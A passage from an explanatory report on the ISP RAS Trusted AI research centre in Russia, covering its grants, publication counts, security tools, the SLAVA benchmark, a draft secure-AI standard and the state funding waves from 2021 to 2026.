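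Turdakov and colleagues also reported criteria for trust in AI systems, which they had not yet tried on real systems, and benchmarks for text, images, video, graphs and tables. Each benchmark is a task with data and models on which researchers can test a defence. The group pointed out that a model can easily be made to resist attack if it need not be accurate or fast. For instance, an attacker cannot change the output of a model that gives the same answer to every question, but such a model is useless. A convincing test of a defence therefore needs a model that performs its task well.

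This explains why the centre's results include *DetIE* (Vasilkovsky, Alekseev and colleagues, 2022), which is not about security. The paper describes a model that extracts facts from text, each as a subject, a relation and an object. On one standard test, the model set a new record for accuracy and ran 3.35 times as fast as the previous best system. Later tests of attacks and defences could realistically use such a model, but building it did not make any AI system more secure.

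The cloud platform was still a concept in October 2022. It was meant to hold trusted models and data, tools for analysing them and the components of a secure development lifecycle, and to run in public or private clouds. The article gives no separate results on detecting backdoors or malicious code in models, although this work was one of the main parts of the programme and one of the best reasons for founding the centre.

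### How much the grant bought

By the end of October 2022 the centre had nine papers at A* conferences and seven articles in first-quartile journals, according to Turdakov and colleagues. The draft targets were one of each for 2021 and three of each for 2022, so the centre exceeded the combined target for the two years in both categories. If all nine A* papers date from 2022, they would be half of the 18 that the government expected from all six centres that year. These comparisons assume that the final targets were the same as those in the draft.

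The numbers say less about the effect of the grant, which could have brought ISP RAS up to 401 million rubles for 2021 and 2022. The article's reference list contains six papers from AAAI, ICML, NeurIPS and ACL, all conferences in the A* class. Three of them show how loosely some of the output was connected to the centre:

| Paper | Conference | First posted online | Authors who list the centre | Support credited to the grant |
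|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pautov and colleagues | AAAI 2022 | September 2021 | None of 6 | Part of the work |
| Gasnikov and colleagues | ICML 2022 | January 2022 | 2 of 9 | Gasnikov's work |
| Vasilkovsky and colleagues | AAAI 2022 | June 2022 | 2 of 9 | Nikolenko's work |

Pautov and colleagues posted CC-Cert online before the government had chosen the winners, so the grant can't have paid for the original result. They credited the grant with part of the support in a later revision, and the money may have gone towards revising or presenting the paper. Vasilkovsky and colleagues presented DetIE at the same conference as CC-Cert, so they had probably also done much of the work before the agreement of 2 November. Kovalev and Gasnikov posted their paper in May 2022, so the grant could have supported more of their work.

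Outside authors were also common. The overview by Turdakov and colleagues has 20 authors, ten of whom do not list ISP RAS as an employer and come from institutions including Moscow State University, MIPT and Skoltech. Affiliations are only a rough guide, because two of these ten, Valentin Malykh and Sergey Nikolenko, list the centre in the DetIE paper. The overview's English abstract wrongly places the centre at the Institute for Systems Analysis, a different Moscow institute where two of the authors work, but the Russian original places it at ISP RAS.

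Paying people at other institutions was a legitimate use of the grant. One of the centre's tasks was to build a community of researchers, and hiring an established mathematician part-time may be the quickest way to start work on a new subject. But such people were already publishing at top conferences and would probably have continued without the centre, so the nine papers are weak evidence that it added nine papers to Russia's output.

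The trusted frameworks can more reasonably be credited to the grant. Checking PyTorch and TensorFlow was a specific task in the centre's programme, the proposed corrections are public, and partners received something they could use. But this work, too, built on earlier tools, since ISP RAS had developed Svace and Sydr before the competition.

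## The grant scheme and the centre after the first wave, 2023 to 2026

### The reviews of 2023

The economic development minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, met the directors of the six centres at ITMO University in July 2023, when the centres were less than two years old. Skoltech (2023) reported that he called the centres "economically viable projects" because they had attracted 2.5 billion rubles of private investment. ITMO University reported that the centres and their 26 industrial partners, including Kaspersky Lab, had launched about 50 applied solutions.

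Private funding exceeded the plan, but this is weak evidence that the centres were viable, because every centre needed a partner to qualify and companies were paying into projects that the state mostly funded. A better test would be whether a centre could continue without its grant. None of the six had to for more than about half a year, because the first grants expired at the end of 2024 and all six hosts won new ones in June 2025.

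On 5 October 2023 the government gave the centres another 107.2 million rubles from its reserve fund. Divided equally, this came to about 18 million each, or 7 per cent on top of that year's ceiling. In return, Order 2715-r required only one result, six supported centres, and a centre counted as supported once it had signed a grant agreement. ISP RAS had signed its agreement in November 2021, so the target could not measure what the extra money achieved.

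The Russian science ministry's *In 2023, Publications on Artificial Intelligence Exceeded Planned Values* counts 77 Russian AI articles in first-quartile journals that year in the Web of Science database and 137 in Scopus. The target was 60, so Russia exceeded it by 28 or 128 per cent, depending on the database. These figures are national and do not show how much the centres contributed.

Three of the centres, not including ISP RAS, described their difficulties at sessions of an expert group at Digital Economy in November 2023. ITMO's researchers said licensing was hard because some customers disliked getting a licence for only one component of a larger product. They also complained of a "cancel culture" in first-quartile journals. After hearing from HSE University, the group advised the ministry to approve changes of plan faster and let centres spend more of their grants on computing.

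### The second wave

By then officials were already choosing a second set of centres. Digital Economy's *Concept for the Selection of AI Research Centres Presented* (2023) describes the plan that the Analytical Center and the government's National Centre for AI Development put forward in March 2023. Six new centres would each serve one sector of the economy and produce software or equipment close to ready for use. The organisers barred the first-wave centres from applying.

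The sector focus was meant to keep centres from concentrating only on fundamental research, as those in the first wave had supposedly done. This criticism was serious because the scheme's call had asked for nearly finished products, but it was overstated. ITMO was building planning software for oil fields, and Kaspersky Lab had put one of ISP RAS's trusted frameworks into a commercial product. The 50 applied solutions Reshetnikov cited are also evidence against the criticism, although he was not replying to it directly.

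The organisers credited the first wave with keeping specialists in Russia. Fewer than 1 per cent of the centres' staff left in 2022, a year when many Russian IT workers emigrated. The grants may have helped, but people who wanted to emigrate may have been less likely to join a state-funded centre.

The government announced the winners on 27 December 2023. Novosibirsk State University (NSU) won with a "smart city" centre. It listed among the other winners the nuclear university MEPhI, St Petersburg State University and Lobachevsky University, which already worked with the ISP RAS centre. In 2021 the Presidium of the Academy had asked for at least three more centres because it was concerned about AI security. The government created six, but they were for industry, cities, health care, transport and logistics.

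### The third wave

The federal project moved to a new national project, Data Economy, and the third competition returned to fundamental research. HSE University reported that all six first-wave hosts won again in June 2025 and that Moscow State University joined them. According to Skoltech (2025), each was to receive about 301 million rubles in 2025 and 375 million in 2026, and industrial partners had to cover at least 30 per cent of the budget. The Strategic Agency for Supporting and Shaping AI Developments (SAPFIR, its Russian acronym), a new project office at the Skolkovo Foundation, managed the competition.

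| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners announced | October 2021 | December 2023 | June 2025 |
| Centres | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Federal money for each centre | Up to 902 million rubles over four years | About 600 million over three years (NSU) | 676 million over two years |
| Share from partners | About 23% planned | About a third (NSU) | At least 30% |

The yearly grants were 20 and 50 per cent above the first wave's later ceiling of 250.6 million rubles, without adjusting for inflation. ISP RAS could therefore have received up to 1.58 billion rubles from the two competitions by the end of 2026, not counting its share of the extra money from 2023.

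Competition was weaker than in 2021. ITMO University reported 19 applications, so more than one in three succeeded, compared with one in six the first time. The repeat winners may have been the best applicants, but they also had an advantage over newcomers because they had received four years of public money to hire researchers, buy equipment and publish papers. Without the scores, it is impossible to say how much each factor mattered.

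The main subjects were now foundation models (large general-purpose models that can be adapted to many tasks), multi-agent systems (in which several AI programs share the work) and elements of strong AI. Skoltech, for example, proposed a set of AI agents to help engineers with tasks from finding data to checking technical drawings. Chernyshenko said that the selection followed ten priority fields that a meeting of leading scientists chose in 2024.

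*Coordination of the Research Agenda in AI in Russia* (2026), a presentation by the Ministry of Economic Development and SAPFIR, groups the third wave's research into five directions, which still include trusted AI under "security, trust and explainability". The exact title and promises of the ISP RAS bid are uncertain because the announcements by HSE, ITMO and Skoltech do not describe it. But the ISP RAS centre kept its name, and its published plans for 2025 to 2027 were to study how to protect models, pass finished tools to fields such as medicine and do more analysis of large models.

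More organisations were also working in ISP RAS's field than in 2021. HSE's new centre promised tools to protect AI models from attacks and manipulation, alongside its main work on making large models cheaper to train and run.

### A wider meaning of "trusted"

Putin revised the national AI strategy in February 2024 and added a definition of trusted AI technologies that is much broader than protection against errors and attacks. The technologies must meet security standards, follow principles of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics, and not harm people, violate their basic rights or damage the interests of society and the state.

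Avetisyan adopted the broader meaning. In a February 2025 presentation, he said cybersecurity was only part of what makes AI trusted. The other part was social, and included dishonest answers from generative models and manipulation of public opinion. He also said AI must not make final decisions where people's lives or health are at stake. He cited a December 2024 Russian poll in which fear that AI might escape human control was the second most common reason for distrust, after faults and errors, and said many of the public's fears were justified. But none of the tools he listed for the centre was designed for an AI system that resists control. They dealt with attacks, stolen models and data, backdoors, bias, unexplained decisions and changes in the data.

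The clearest product of the social side of the centre's work is SLAVA (Sociopolitical Landscape and Value Analysis), developed with the state academy RANEPA. It tests language models on about 14,000 questions about history, social studies, politics and geography, many of them from Russian state examinations. Avetisyan presented it under the heading "censoring large models" and reported that models answered few questions correctly. In *Developing Secure Software that Implements AI Technologies* (2026), Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov of ISP RAS explained that the test uses official sources close to the position of the Russian state and ranks questions by how provocative they are.

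A high score on SLAVA therefore means that a model agrees with those sources. That is probably the same as being right about the length of a river, but on a disputed event in recent history a model could score well by repeating a false official claim. The test also does not measure whether an attacker could tamper with the model. It fits the strategy's clause on the interests of the state better than it fits the purpose for which ISP RAS founded the centre.

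### Tools, papers and a draft standard

Most of the centre's work still concerned security. In December 2024 ISP RAS announced tools against data poisoning, according to *New Tools for Protection against "Poisoning" of AI Training Databases Created at ISP RAS* (2024). The announcement included no test results.

The cloud platform that was only a concept in 2022 had also become a working product, the Trusted AI Platform. Padaryan and colleagues presented its roadmap in May 2026. By then the platform could test models for vulnerability to adversarial inputs, poisoning and privacy attacks, but could defend them only against adversarial inputs. Defences against poisoning were due in the second quarter of 2026, more than a year after the announcement of the poisoning tools. Those tools may have worked separately from the platform, or only on some kinds of model.

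The platform handled images, video, tables and some time series. Support for classifying texts was still to come, a serious gap when language models were the most widely used form of AI. The centre had other ways of examining language models, including GRACE-LLM, a system it built with RANEPA that generates test questions, rewords them without changing their meaning and compares the answers of more than 50 models.

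Avetisyan counted more than 70 papers at A* conferences and in first-quartile journals by the end of 2024. The 2021 draft targets totalled 30 for the four years, so the centre more than doubled its target if the final figures were similar. Math-Net.Ru, a Russian database of mathematical publications, lists 548 publications by 293 authors in its entry *Research Center of the Trusted Artificial Intelligence ISP RAS*. That total is hard to interpret because it may include work that the centre's members did elsewhere. Avetisyan's count is more useful, but like the 2022 count, it does not show how much the centre itself added.

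The institute's work on regulation may have a more lasting influence than its papers. It drafted a national standard for developing secure AI software, working within a technical committee of FSTEC. The draft extends Russia's 2024 standard for secure software development to cover models as well as code. It also adds two processes, one for managing datasets, including checks for manipulated data, and one for secure training.

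The requirements apply to how developers work at every stage of a system's life. Avetisyan had pointed out in 2023 that a certified model changes whenever someone retrains it. The requirements partly address this problem because developers can repeat the same process after retraining, but following it does not guarantee that the new parameters are safe.

ISP RAS may also have a conflict of interest. The draft calls for trusted machine-learning frameworks, and ISP RAS makes two, TrustTorch and TrustFlow. The institute has good reason to know what a secure framework needs, but it would benefit if developers had to use its products. The seriousness of any conflict depends largely on who decides which frameworks count as trusted. By May 2026, one developer had tried out the draft, and ISP RAS hoped to see it adopted that year, a plan its researchers called optimistic.

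In 2024, ISP RAS also helped found a consortium for research on AI security, together with the Academy of Cryptography and a technical centre for digital cryptography, with support from the digital development ministry. The institute's Vartan Padaryan chaired the working group on secure development. Avetisyan listed seven consortium members in February 2025. Three months later, Padaryan's *Secure Development of AI Technologies* (2025) listed 23, including the bank VTB and several security companies. Padaryan argued that legal rules alone could not make AI trustworthy, because developers also needed tools.

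The consortium was also asked to review a draft concept for a shared register of trusted AI solutions. The design was due by December 2025, according to the project's work plan for that year. The plan is evidence that the register was a serious proposal, but not that anyone could use it.

### Closed conferences and scarce chips

The scheme's main measure of success was papers at A* conferences, and Putin had set a target of at least 450 by 2030, five times the goal for 2024. However, the ministry and SAPFIR stated in their 2026 presentation that most of these conferences were restricted for Russian scientists. The presentation does not name the conferences or explain whether the obstacle was sanctions, visas, payments or the organisers' own policies. It proposes creating new venues, but papers presented there would count towards the target only if the venues reached the A* class.

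Computing power was also short. Russia had no suitable chips of its own and had trouble importing them, and the ministry and SAPFIR blamed this for slower scientific progress. They also criticised Russian rules and proposals, including compulsory certification of every AI model and a 70-day approval process for foreigners taking part in AI research. Padaryan and colleagues held one similar view, that legal requirements should match what existing technology can check.

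The effect on industrial partners is harder to trace. ITMO's partners in 2021 included the Russian branches of Siemens and Huawei. The three it named for 2025 and 2026 were Sberbank, the oil company Tatneft and an association for digital technology in industry. ITMO did not say when or why the foreign companies left. None of these accounts records ISP RAS losing a partner or a paper because of sanctions.

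### The centre at the end of 2026

Denis Turdakov, the lead author of the 2022 overview, was head of the centre by September 2025. That month he was to moderate a session on trusted AI that ISP RAS organised in Yerevan, the last in an international series on research priorities, according to Russian-Armenian University's *AI Foresight Session on Trusted AI to Take Place in Yerevan* (2025). He was still presenting the centre's work in May 2026. Avetisyan was still director of ISP RAS in December 2026, when CNews listed him and the first deputy director of FSTEC among the speakers invited to the institute's annual conference.

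The centre's federal funding after 2026 is less certain, because the third-wave grants cover only two years. In November 2025, Chernyshenko promised a fourth wave, as TASS reported in *Russia selected 13 research teams as part of federal project*, but he gave no date or budget. Six months later, the ministry and SAPFIR still counted 13 centres, all from the second and third waves.

Meanwhile, interest in trusted AI was growing. In August, the Vedomosti column *A Seat Belt for AI* (2026) suggested that it could become a new Russian specialisation. *Trust, but Hack* (Antipov, 2026) reported that in November IT companies proposed testing grounds for AI security, where systems would be tested for, among other things, the ability to undo their own actions. The ISP RAS working group had planned a testing ground of its own in 2025. The ability to undo an action matters most for AI agents, which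 can delete files or send money, but the tests on the centre's 2026 roadmap were mainly for models that classify data or make predictions.
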